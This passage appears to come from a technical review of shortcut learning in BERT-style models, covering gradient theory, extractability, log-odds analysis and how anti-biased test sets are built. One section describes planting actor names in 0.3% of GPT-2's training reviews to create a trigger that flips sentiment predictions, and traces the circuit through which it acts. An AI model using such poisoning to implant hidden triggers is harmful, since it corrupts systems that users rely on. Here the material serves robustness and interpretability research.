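In the ten invented pairs of the first section, "not" has c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, so c(2ρ − 1) is 0.3. Suppose a second feature reflects the intended rule, occurs in every pair and is right 95% of the time, so its c(2ρ − 1) is 0.9. If both features were the same size, the second would gain influence three times as fast as "not". If the second were only a third as large as "not", its b² would be a ninth as large, and "not" would gain influence three times as fast.

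An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p(correct label), so examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence barely change them. Suppose a cue occurs in every example and is right 80% of the time. Its weight grows until the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the label the cue indicates. At that point, the 80% of examples that fit the cue each have an effect of 0.2, and the 20% that contradict it each have an effect of 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancel out (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8).

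The average effect per example has now fallen from 0.5 to 0.32. If the intended feature is unrelated to the cue, the gradient that increases its weight has shrunk in the same proportion. The average falls to 0.18 with a cue that is right 90% of the time, and to 0.02 with one that is right 99% of the time. The classifier can still learn the intended rule, but once it relies on an accurate cue, training does much less to strengthen that rule.

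BERT is far more complicated than this, since fine-tuning changes the features as well as their weights. But experiments on deep networks point to the same two properties. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). It found that networks rely too much on the more available feature and too little on a more predictive one.

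### A planted cue

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) give the clearest demonstration in BERT, in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They added a number to the end of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They tried four versions, in which the number matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs. In the 90% version, 27% of all training pairs had a right number and 3% had a wrong one.

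They then made two test sets in which every pair had a number. The number always pointed to the correct label in one set and to the wrong label in the other, a *reversed test* on which a model that used only the number would score 0%. When BERT had seen only a small fraction of the training data, its accuracy rose to 100% on the first set and fell almost to 0% on the reversed test. This happened in all four versions, but the effect was stronger when the number was more reliable.

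BERT also learned the cue from very little data:

| Training | Ordinary pairs | Right numbers | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, seen once | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| 2,000 examples, seen three times | 61% | 98% | 8% |

In the second row, BERT labelled 61% of the ordinary pairs correctly, well above the 33% expected from guessing. So it had learned something besides the number, but a wrong number still overrode it on almost every pair. BERT may not have learned the intended rule, though, since a model can score 55% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone.

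A number at the end of a sentence is much easier for a model to detect than any natural cue. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied natural cues in LCQMC, a Chinese paraphrase detection dataset of 239,000 question pairs. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. For example, the word for "handy" occurred in 35 examples, of which 33 were matches. About 41% of the training examples contained at least one biased word. When BERT was trained on these examples first, the loss fell faster than in random order, and when it was trained on them last, the loss fell more slowly until training reached them. RoBERTa and ERNIE, a similar model from Baidu, behaved the same way.

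This fits the idea that networks learn cues first, but the definition of a biased word is loose. If both labels are equally common, a word unrelated to the label that occurs three times has a one in four chance of appearing with the same label each time. Examples with biased words may also be easier for reasons unrelated to those words.

### Why the intended rule lags behind

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, controlled for such differences by giving every question an easy and a hard version. Their task was reading comprehension, which means finding the answer to a question in a passage. One question was "When did Luther graduate?", and the passage said that he received his master's degree in 1506. In the hard version, the passage also gave the year he entered university, so a model had to connect "graduate" with "received his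 master's degree". In the easy version, they deleted the sentence with that year, so any model that looked for a date would find the answer.

They first trained BERT on each version separately. It reached an F1 score of 90% on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. They also blocked part of BERT's final layer to see how much of it BERT needed for each version. BERT needed 96 of the layer's units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones. It could learn both, but the shortcut took fewer steps and units.

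Lai and colleagues then trained on mixtures of the two versions. In the first few passes through the data, scores on easy questions rose much faster than scores on hard ones. For BiDAF, a reading comprehension network that predates BERT, the gap peaked at 27 points when 10% of the training questions were easy, then narrowed to 24 as the network improved on the hard ones. When 90% were easy, the network answered about 85% of the easy test questions correctly, and its score on the hard ones barely changed over the next 800 steps. BiDAF's final score on hard questions fell from 69% with no easy questions in training to 55% when 90% were easy, and BERT showed a similar decline. Lai and colleagues suggest that the few unsolved questions provided too little training signal for the network to learn anything harder, as one would expect from the shrinking average in the toy classifier.

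The hard questions were imperfect because their paraphrases came from machine translation, from English to German to Chinese and back. In a sample of 36 answerable hard questions, only 30 needed the paraphrase. But this flaw would have made the two versions more alike, so the true difference is probably larger.

Without a cue, BERT can need many training examples to learn even a simple rule. In an experiment from 2021, researchers gave BERT premises such as "John is on the left side of Mary", followed by a hypothesis that repeated the premise (entailment), swapped the names (contradiction) or brought in a third person (neutral). They chose the names at random, so no word predicted the label. BERT needed 100 training examples to pass 99% accuracy on new names. It needed 3,000 when the researchers added sentences with "right side", and about 30,000 to do as well when fruits and vegetables replaced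 the people.

They then added words to each example that stated whether the two sentences used the same relation and whether the names were in the same order. With this help, BERT scored 99.9% on the fruits and vegetables after 20 examples. BERT had been able to learn the rule all along but had difficulty comparing the names. Even 30,000 examples is less than a tenth of MNLI's training set, so the learning was slow only by the standards of such a simple task, but MNLI requires a model to learn far more than two relations.

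### How easily BERT can extract a feature

Pretraining determines much of what BERT can easily learn in fine-tuning. A simple classifier can use BERT's vectors to identify who did what to whom in a sentence with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT often doesn't use this information and relies instead on word overlap, which occurs mostly in training pairs labeled as entailment. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a network would rely on the less reliable of two features when it can detect both. They hypothesized that this depends on how easily the network can extract each feature and how many counterexamples to the less reliable one appear in training.

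They measured extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had adapted for studying language models. Imagine that two people have the same sentences, but only one knows which of them contain a certain feature, and has to send this information in as few bits as possible. The sender starts with a small block of n₁ sentences, at one bit each. Both people then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on, with ever more training data. The total cost is

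MDL = n₁ − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability from the classifier trained on the first i blocks. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples costs few bits. The ratio MDL(cue) / MDL(target) is therefore above 1 when the target feature, the one that truly determines the label, is easier to extract than the cue.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which is harder to detect and required over 1,000 times as many bits as the cue, the network kept relying on the cue even when a large part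 of the training data consisted of counterexamples.

They then fine-tuned BERT and other pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of targets and cues. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both the target and the cue. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a counterexample, which is ungrammatical but still has the singular noun. They varied the share of counterexamples in training from 0% to 50%.

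For each model, they ranked the 20 pairs twice, by relative extractability and by the model's average test score across all these settings. The rank correlation (1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, another pretrained transformer. It was only 0.14 for a network that started from older word vectors. That network needed 50% counterexamples on most tasks, regardless of the features. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, BERT learned the target even with no counterexamples.

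These correlations are strong, but they do not prove that extractability causes reliance, as Lovering and colleagues point out. Their classifiers also updated the whole pretrained network instead of reading fixed vectors, so MDL partly measures how quickly fine-tuning can learn a feature in isolation. It's not very surprising that this predicts which of two features fine-tuning learns when both are present. The result is still useful because it lets us estimate in advance which cues a model will be hard to wean off. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labels.

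After fine-tuning, a network can represent a cue clearly without depending on it much. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied the same measure of extractability to models that researchers had trained to resist overlap and negation cues, and found that the cues were easier to extract from these models.

### Adding up the evidence

Speed explains why a cue comes first, but not why it keeps its influence once training has finished. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the end point for a simple linear classifier. The data have one real feature and any number of cues, each of which points to the correct label with a fixed probability. Once we know the label, whether one feature is right tells us nothing about the others. With unlimited data, a feature that is right with probability u adds or subtracts

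λ(u) = ln [ u / (1 − u) ],

its log-odds. It adds this amount to the score for the correct label when it points there and subtracts it otherwise. The classifier is right whenever the total is above zero.

Suppose the real feature is right 80% of the time and a single cue is right 90% of the time. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 2.20, so the cue determines the prediction whenever they disagree. If the real feature is right 95% of the time, its log-odds are 2.94 and it determines the prediction instead. The table shows the score for the correct label in each case.

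| Real feature | Cue | Score, real feature right 80% of the time | Score, real feature right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| right | wrong | **−0.8** | 0.7 |
| wrong | right | 0.8 | **−0.7** |
| wrong | wrong | **−3.6** | **−5.1** |

In the 80% case, the classifier always predicts the label that the cue indicates. It scores 90% on the original test set and 0% on a reversed test, although the real feature alone would have scored 80% on both. The classifier has learned the real feature and gives it exactly the weight that its reliability justifies. Training also worked correctly, because 90% is the best possible score on data like the training set, so collecting more of the same data would not help.

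In the 95% case, the classifier scores 95% on both tests and no answer changes when the cue is reversed, so accuracy alone would not reveal that the cue still has the same weight as before. When the real feature is right, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.4% if the cue agrees and 68% if it does not.

Cues can also outweigh a real feature together when neither would alone. For example, two cues that are each right 85% of the time have log-odds of 1.73 each, which add up to more than a real feature's 2.94. Training a classifier to ignore one cue can make some of its answers worse. Suppose a real feature is right 80% of the time (1.39), one cue is right 85% of the time (1.73) and another is right 70% of the time (0.85). On examples where only the stronger cue is wrong, the total is 1.39 + 0.85 − 1.73 = 0.51, and the classifier is right. If a developer trains it to ignore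 the weaker cue, the total drops to −0.34 and the classifier gets the same examples wrong. Alavi proves that the worst result over all such groups of examples never gets worse as a developer neutralises more cues, even though results for individual groups can.

The size of a feature does not appear in λ, so in this model a feature that is hard to extract takes longer to learn but ends up with the same influence as if it were easy to extract. This changes if the real feature and the cue are both right on every training example, because their log-odds are then infinite. Gradient descent then moves towards the rule that separates the two labels by the widest margin, and each feature's influence is proportional to the square of its size. A cue twice as large as the real feature has four times its influence, and the classifier scores 0% on a reversed test despite having a perfect feature available.

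A single counterexample in training would stop the linear model from relying on the cue, because the widest-margin rule that fits the counterexample gives the cue no weight. Large networks can memorise the counterexample instead. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) note that networks can reach almost zero loss on counterexamples in the training set and still get new ones wrong.

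Lim and colleagues also show that the widest-margin effect is not the only reason why cues persist. They study a linear network trained with squared error on data that form clusters, where the examples in a cluster share a feature. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles and all at a distance of 1 from the origin, a feature's final weight is

w = π / (V + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average spread within clusters. Without any spread, every feature has a weight of 1, however rare it is. With a spread of 0.5, a feature shared by 45% of the examples has a weight of 0.47, and one shared by 5% has a weight of 0.09. So common features keep an advantage after training has converged, as long as the examples that share them differ in other ways.

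Both theories are about linear classifiers, and their tests on deep networks used images. In Alavi's simulations, the additive rule disagreed with the fitted linear classifier on only 0.4% of 7,680 comparisons, and nearly all the disagreements were close calls, but the simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions. Text mostly violates them, because cues like "not" are often part of the intended rule rather than independent evidence. I would therefore use the log-odds to understand how a cue can dominate, but not to predict a score for BERT.

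### Inside a network: actor names in GPT-2

None of this shows where in a network the cue has its effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced one shortcut through GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 decoder model. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using about 25,000 reviews shortened to two sentences each. In about 72 of these (0.3%), they replaced an actor's name with one of two chosen names, so that the "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones.

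They tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, each with the original name, the good actor and the bad actor:

| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Changing the name to the misleading one lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and pointed to the correct label 80% of the time, the misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

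A rare cue can dominate the network's predictions on the few examples that contain it, once the network has seen it often enough to learn it. This is because log-odds depend on how reliable a cue is when it occurs, not how often it occurs. The effect on overall accuracy can still be small, since a cue in 0.3% of the examples can add at most 0.15 percentage points to the accuracy of random guessing.

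Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which parts of GPT-2 were responsible. A transformer's layers contain *attention heads*, which copy information from one word's position to another, and small networks called *MLPs*, which process each position separately. The model predicts the label from the last position, where each part contributes to the scores of "positive" and "negative". The researchers ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a neutral name. They then repeated the first run, replacing one part's output with its output from the second. If the difference between the two label scores changed a lot, that part helped carry the name's effect.

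On 200 positive reviews with the bad actor, three attention heads in the late layers stood out, above all head 2 in layer 11. It attended more to the bad actor's name than to random names, and when it did, it pushed the prediction further towards one label. Tracing the effect backwards showed that the heads depended mostly on MLPs at the name's position, especially the one in the first layer. This early MLP seems to retrieve information about the name, which the late heads then use to push the prediction towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, since the name can push the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review.

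They also measured how much of the effect this route explains. They gave the model reviews with a random name, but inserted the activations that the bad actor's name produces along the route from the first MLP through the three heads. On positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the inserted activations alone lowered it by 11.0, or 57% of the full effect. On negative reviews, where the bad actor's name makes the right answer easier, the inserted activations reproduced 69% of the effect, so in both cases the rest must travel by other routes.

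Switching off the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the model did not need these heads for ordinary reviews. Nearly all the remaining loss was on negative reviews with the good actor.

These results come from GPT-2, not BERT, and cover only actors' names. Eshuijs and colleagues chose a decoder partly because information in it flows only forwards and is easier to trace. In BERT, the vector at a name's position also depends on the words after it, so a late head that attends to that position may be using much more than the name. BERT may well have similar heads, but we can't establish that from an experiment on GPT-2.

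### Which words affect BERT's predictions

Joshi and colleagues' removal experiment showed that RoBERTa was using word overlap, but did not identify which parts of the network were responsible. Other researchers have used attribution methods, which score each input word by how much it contributed to a prediction.

Du, Yan and colleagues applied LIME to their Chinese question pairs. LIME estimates each word's influence by changing the words of an input many times and fitting a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. In BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa, biased words were among the four most influential words about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% of the time on a third. Randomly chosen words ranked that high much less often.

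The models did not always lean towards the label that the biased words indicated. When the most influential word was one associated with matching questions, the models predicted "match" 26% more often on one test set and 6% more often on another, but there was almost no difference on the third. When it was one associated with non-matching questions, the models leaned slightly away from the indicated label on one test set, which Du, Yan and colleagues attribute to a competing cue, word overlap.

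In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and FEVER. They ranked the words in the training data by a measure that favours frequent words associated with a label, and took the top 5%. To find the most influential word in each example, they used integrated gradients, which adds up each word's effect on the prediction as its vector grows from zero to its actual value. In 25% of the MNLI examples and 11% of the FEVER examples, that word was in the top 5%. In one MNLI pair, the premise was about increasing national savings to 19 and the hypothesis was that they were 18 now. BERT wrongly answered "entailment", apparently because of the number 18.

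These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random word would be in the top 5%. The list consists largely of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, which make up much of any sentence. The researchers also measured influence only in the layers they added on top of BERT. The vectors that enter those layers already combine each word with its context, so the influence of the vector at "not" may not come from the word "not" alone. Even a perfect attribution method could not tell a shortcut from the intended rule here, since both use "not".

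## How anti-biased test sets are built

A shortcut and the intended rule can use the same word, but they give different answers on counterexamples. An anti-biased test set contains enough counterexamples to break or reverse the link between the shortcut's cue and the label. The task stays the same, so a model that applies the intended rule should do about as well as on the original test set. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, call the counterexamples themselves anti-biased.

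Models can score poorly on a test that isn't anti-biased. Longer sentences or rarer words would make NLI harder for every model, whether or not it used a shortcut. A test from another domain may keep the cue, as MNLI's mismatched genres probably did. It may also change other things along with the cue, as Haroon's second collection of Urdu news changed both length and topic.

In an adversarial attack, the attacker looks for a small change to one input that makes a particular model change its answer, although the correct answer stays the same. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe this as almost the opposite of their own method, which changes the correct answer and does not involve a model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language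 Inference*, use "adversarial" more loosely, for any test on which NLI models do worse than on their usual test set.

### Neutralised and reversed tests

How far accuracy falls depends on what the test does to the cue. On a *neutralised test* the cue is uninformative, and on a *reversed test* it always points to the wrong label. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a model correctly applies the intended rule to a share k of the items. On the rest it follows a cue that is right with probability p in the original data. Its expected scores are

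- original test: k + (1 − k)p
- neutralised test: k + (1 − k)/2
- reversed test: k

With a cue that is right 80% of the time, the scores are:

| Share k | Original | Neutralised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 65% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model with k = 0.3 loses 21 points on the neutralised test and 56 on the reversed one, although it relies on the cue equally in both. The original test also hardly separates the models. Raising k from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 8 points there, compared with 20 on the neutralised test and 40 on the reversed one.

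All three formulas have the form k + (1 − k)q, where q is the cue's accuracy on the test. In a neutralised test with three labels, q is 1/3. Many real tests fall between neutralised and reversed, so it helps to work out q before interpreting a score.

The formula assumes that k is the same on the old and new items, and that each answer comes entirely from the rule or entirely from the cue. The log-odds classifier in the previous section instead weighs both the rule and the cue on every item.

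### Mirroring: FEVER-Symmetric

The FEVER annotators' habit of adding "not" left strong cues in the claims. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. A BERT model given only the claims scored 61.7% on the three-label development set, where chance is 33.3%.

To remove these cues, Schuster and colleagues started from 239 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence. For each pair they wrote a second claim and second evidence with the same relation to each other, but about a contrary fact. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

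| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | supported (original) | refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | refuted | supported |

In FEVER-Symmetric, every sentence appears once with each label, so no phrase in the claim or the evidence alone can predict the label. The full set has 956 pairs and leaves out the label "not enough information". Niven and Kao mirrored their argument data in a similar way.

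BERT scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set and 58.3% on the new pairs. Schuster and colleagues later averaged 57.5% on the new pairs over five runs. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reported 56.5%, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reported 55.1%.

These scores leave out the original pairs, and the three new pairs in each group of four are not quite balanced. The new claim appears with both labels, so a claim-only model gets exactly one of those two pairs right. The original claim appears only with the label opposite to its original one, so the model gets that pair right only if it would have got the original wrong. If its accuracy on the originals is p, its expected score on the new pairs is

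q = (1 + (1 − p)) / 3 = (2 − p) / 3.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a claim-only RoBERTa model scored 79% on two-label FEVER, which gives a q of 40%. The published scores therefore come from a test that is partly reversed. This may help explain why a small, cue-prone model in *Learning from others' mistakes* scored only 43.1%. Another possible reason is that a model trained on all three FEVER labels can answer "not enough information", which is never correct on this test.

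With k = 0.3, p = 0.79 and q = 0.40, the formula gives 85% on the original data and 58% on the new pairs, close to BERT's 86.2% and 58.3%. BERT's results are therefore about what one would expect from a model that uses the evidence 30% of the time and otherwise predicts from the claim alone. But the match is only rough evidence that BERT works this way, because k was a free parameter and p came from a different model.

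Mirroring prevents a model from scoring well by relying on remembered facts or on phrases such as "did not". BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, which describes Tim Roth as English, but half of the pairs about him use evidence that contradicts this. Schuster and colleagues suspected that world knowledge was not the main reason for the high claim-only scores. An older claim-only network scored 54.1% with randomly initialised word vectors and only slightly more, 57.3%, with pretrained ones.

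Training on part of a mirrored test set can turn the rest into a reversed one. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) divided FEVER-Symmetric claims at random into five parts, then trained on four and tested on the fifth. The mirror image of a test claim was therefore usually in the training data, and the wording learned from it pointed to the wrong label for the test claim. Two simple baselines had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.36 and 0.33 on claims with a mirror image, compared with about 0.60 for both on claims without one. Any split should therefore keep mirrored items together.

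### Swapping words: PAWS

In paraphrase detection, shared words are a common cue. About 1,000 pairs in QQP contain exactly the same words, and 80% of them are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset of pairs with high word overlap, many of which differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

One program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or with a category such as "location". It then rearranges the words while keeping the sequence of tags the same. A language model scores how probable each new sentence is, and the program keeps the best one only if it is nearly as probable as the original. About 3% of the source sentences produced a usable pair.

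The Quora questions yielded 16,280 such pairs. Annotators corrected or rejected the new sentences without seeing the originals, and five raters then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues kept the 12,665 pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

Swapping words in a sentence usually changes its meaning, so most pairs made this way are not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues added more paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. The whole dataset has 108,463 pairs, including extra training pairs.

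BERT, fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on the 677 Quora pairs in PAWS set aside for testing. Only 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT's score is what a model would get by judging about 3% of the pairs correctly and answering "paraphrase" to the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, that model would score about 52%, so the drop from QQP would be 39 points instead of 57.

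BERT can learn to classify most PAWS pairs correctly. After Zhang and colleagues added 11,988 of these pairs to the training data, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS and still scored 90.5% on QQP. A model that ignored word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS, so BERT was probably not just learning a new set of word cues.

A similar method can test models that learned a cue in pretraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) swapped events in reasoning problems so that the scenarios contradicted common sense. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 67% on the PrOntoQA dataset. It fell less on CLadder, but accuracy there was close to random even before the swap, so it had little room to fall.

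### Filling templates and adding text

Templates let test designers control every word. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a test of word overlap in NLI, for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They filled patterns such as "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with words from a list. In one example, the premise is "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis is "The actor ran", which reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. A single template can produce a thousand examples with known labels, but the examples are less varied and sound less natural.

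A program can also add text to existing items without changing their labels. Liu and colleagues included "stress tests" that append phrases such as "and true is true" to the hypothesis. If every hypothesis gets the same phrase, the phrase can't help predict the label. A drop in accuracy might still come from the odd wording rather than from reliance on a cue. Another of these stress tests adds spelling errors, which make the text noisier but don't break any particular link between a cue and a label.

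### Minimal edits

The methods described so far require the designer to know the cue in advance, but minimal edits can also catch unknown cues. Someone changes an item just enough to make a different label correct, so any cue in the unchanged part still points to the original label, which is now wrong. If the edit removes the cue, for example by deleting "not", the new item does not test that cue.

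Gardner and colleagues call a test item and its edited versions a *contrast set*. They made such sets for ten datasets, and most of the editors had helped create the dataset they were editing. In one item, they changed the claim that school uniforms should "be worn" to the claim that they should "be banned", so an argument against uniforms now supported the claim. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. The editors worked without seeing any model's answers, so that the tests would not be biased towards one model's weaknesses.

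Besides accuracy, they measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. The table shows the four datasets on which they also tested people. IMDb contains film reviews, PERSPECTRUM contains arguments for and against claims, and the other two test reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
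|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | XLNet-based | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Consistency is useful because the edit changes the correct label, so a model that predicts the same label for both versions must get one wrong. On IMDb, BERT misclassified 6.2% of original reviews and 15.8% of edited ones. These rates add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of contrast sets it failed, so it can rarely have misclassified both versions of a review. Nearly all of its failures were therefore reviews where it predicted the same label before and after the edit.

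Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers make similar edits, called counterfactual revisions. For SNLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the original pair's two incorrect labels. For example, they changed the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" to "A woman is reading something about scissors" and kept the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". The test data have 800 pairs with new premises and 800 with new hypotheses.

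| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | New premises | New hypotheses | Both sets of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only network | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% | 34.3% |
| BERT with both sentences | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 64.3% |

The hypothesis-only network's 15.4% is close to the 15.5% expected from the test's design. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each of the other labels, and the network gives it the same label every time because it doesn't see the premise. If it got the original pair right, it gets both new pairs wrong, and if it got the original wrong, it gets one of the two right. Since it got 69% of the original pairs right, its expected score is (1 − 0.69)/2 = 15.5%. The new premises alone therefore form a nearly reversed test. Combining the two sets of edits gives a neutralised test, on which the network scores close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

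If we use the hypothesis-only scores as q, BERT's results imply k = 0.46 on the new premises and k = 0.45 on the new hypotheses. A model with k = 0.46 would score only 83% on SNLI, but BERT scored 90.4%, so cues in the hypothesis probably do not explain the whole drop. BERT may have used cues that involve both sentences, or the edited pairs may be harder or have more wrong labels.

Language models can now write such edits. Román Jaimes prompted one to change a premise as little as possible to fit a chosen label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Keeping the hypothesis fixed stops the language model from adding its own cues there, which matters because different language models seem to write similar cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from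 other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones. The new premises could still contain cues, so a premise-only baseline would be a sensible check.

### Selecting existing items

The easiest method is to filter an existing test set, which requires no new examples. Gururangan and colleagues made a "hard" subset of SNLI from the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. That classifier scores 0% on the subset by construction, so predictions based on the cues it learned are always wrong there. A different hypothesis-only model would make different errors and score above zero.

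In *HypoNLI* (2020), Liu and colleagues instead looked for surface patterns that strongly indicate a label, and selected pairs whose correct label differs from the one the pattern indicates. They used 370 of these pairs from MNLI, and BERT-base scored 73.9% on them, compared with 83.5% on MNLI as a whole. Reif and Schwartz automated the selection and applied it to the training data as well.

Selected items come from the same writers and instructions as the rest of the dataset, which rules out differences in style between old and new text. But selection raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a three-label dataset are wrong, and a cue-only classifier gets 70% of the correctly labelled items right. It would agree with a wrong label perhaps 15% of the time. Out of 100 items, it would disagree with the label on 28.5 correctly labelled ones and about 4 mislabelled ones. These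 items form the hard subset, so about 13% of it is mislabelled, and even a perfect model would lose points on that part.

A recent variant aims to neutralise cues by removing items. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) applies it to questions about images, where the cue-only model sees the text but not the image. The paper trains this model on part of the test set and tests it on the rest, which can reveal regularities that are absent from any training data. A program then repeatedly deletes the questions that are easiest to answer from the text alone. As a control, the paper compares each result with the result of deleting the same number of questions at random.

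### Controls for a fair test

A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret if the new items are no worse in other respects, so the labels should be checked first. Two people labelled 285 of the FEVER-Symmetric pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the 50% agreement expected by chance, was 0.88. Label errors could therefore explain perhaps 6 of the 28 points that BERT lost. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each edited NLI pair and discarded about 9% of the data. Some doubtful labels remained. For example, the pair about scissors is labelled a contradiction, although a woman reading about scissors could also be using a tool.

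The sentences must also be plausible, because an absurd one may give the answer away. If a template turned "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence without comparing it to the first. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by choosing nouns that made sensible subjects and objects for all their verbs. Zhang and colleagues randomized the order of the sentences in each pair to hide which one a program had written.

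Edited text can still differ from the original in style. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the NLI edits, it did little or no better than always giving the more common answer. Unfamiliar style could therefore explain part of a drop in accuracy on the edited reviews, but is less likely to explain the drop on NLI.

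Unfamiliar vocabulary is another possible cause of errors. A model that has only seen "believe" with a noun after it, as in "I believed the man", may misread "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". To limit such errors, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that MNLI's training data contains at least 50 times in each construction they needed. Every word in FEVER-Symmetric also occurs in FEVER, and PAWS's swapped sentences reuse the words of the originals.

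Human scores show whether the new items are simply harder. In Gardner and colleagues' tests, researchers who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, along with the edited versions. Their score was 0.4 points lower on the edited film reviews, while BERT's was 9.6 points lower, so greater difficulty can explain little of BERT's drop. On Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop could be due to harder questions.

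## Argument comprehension: from 77% to chance

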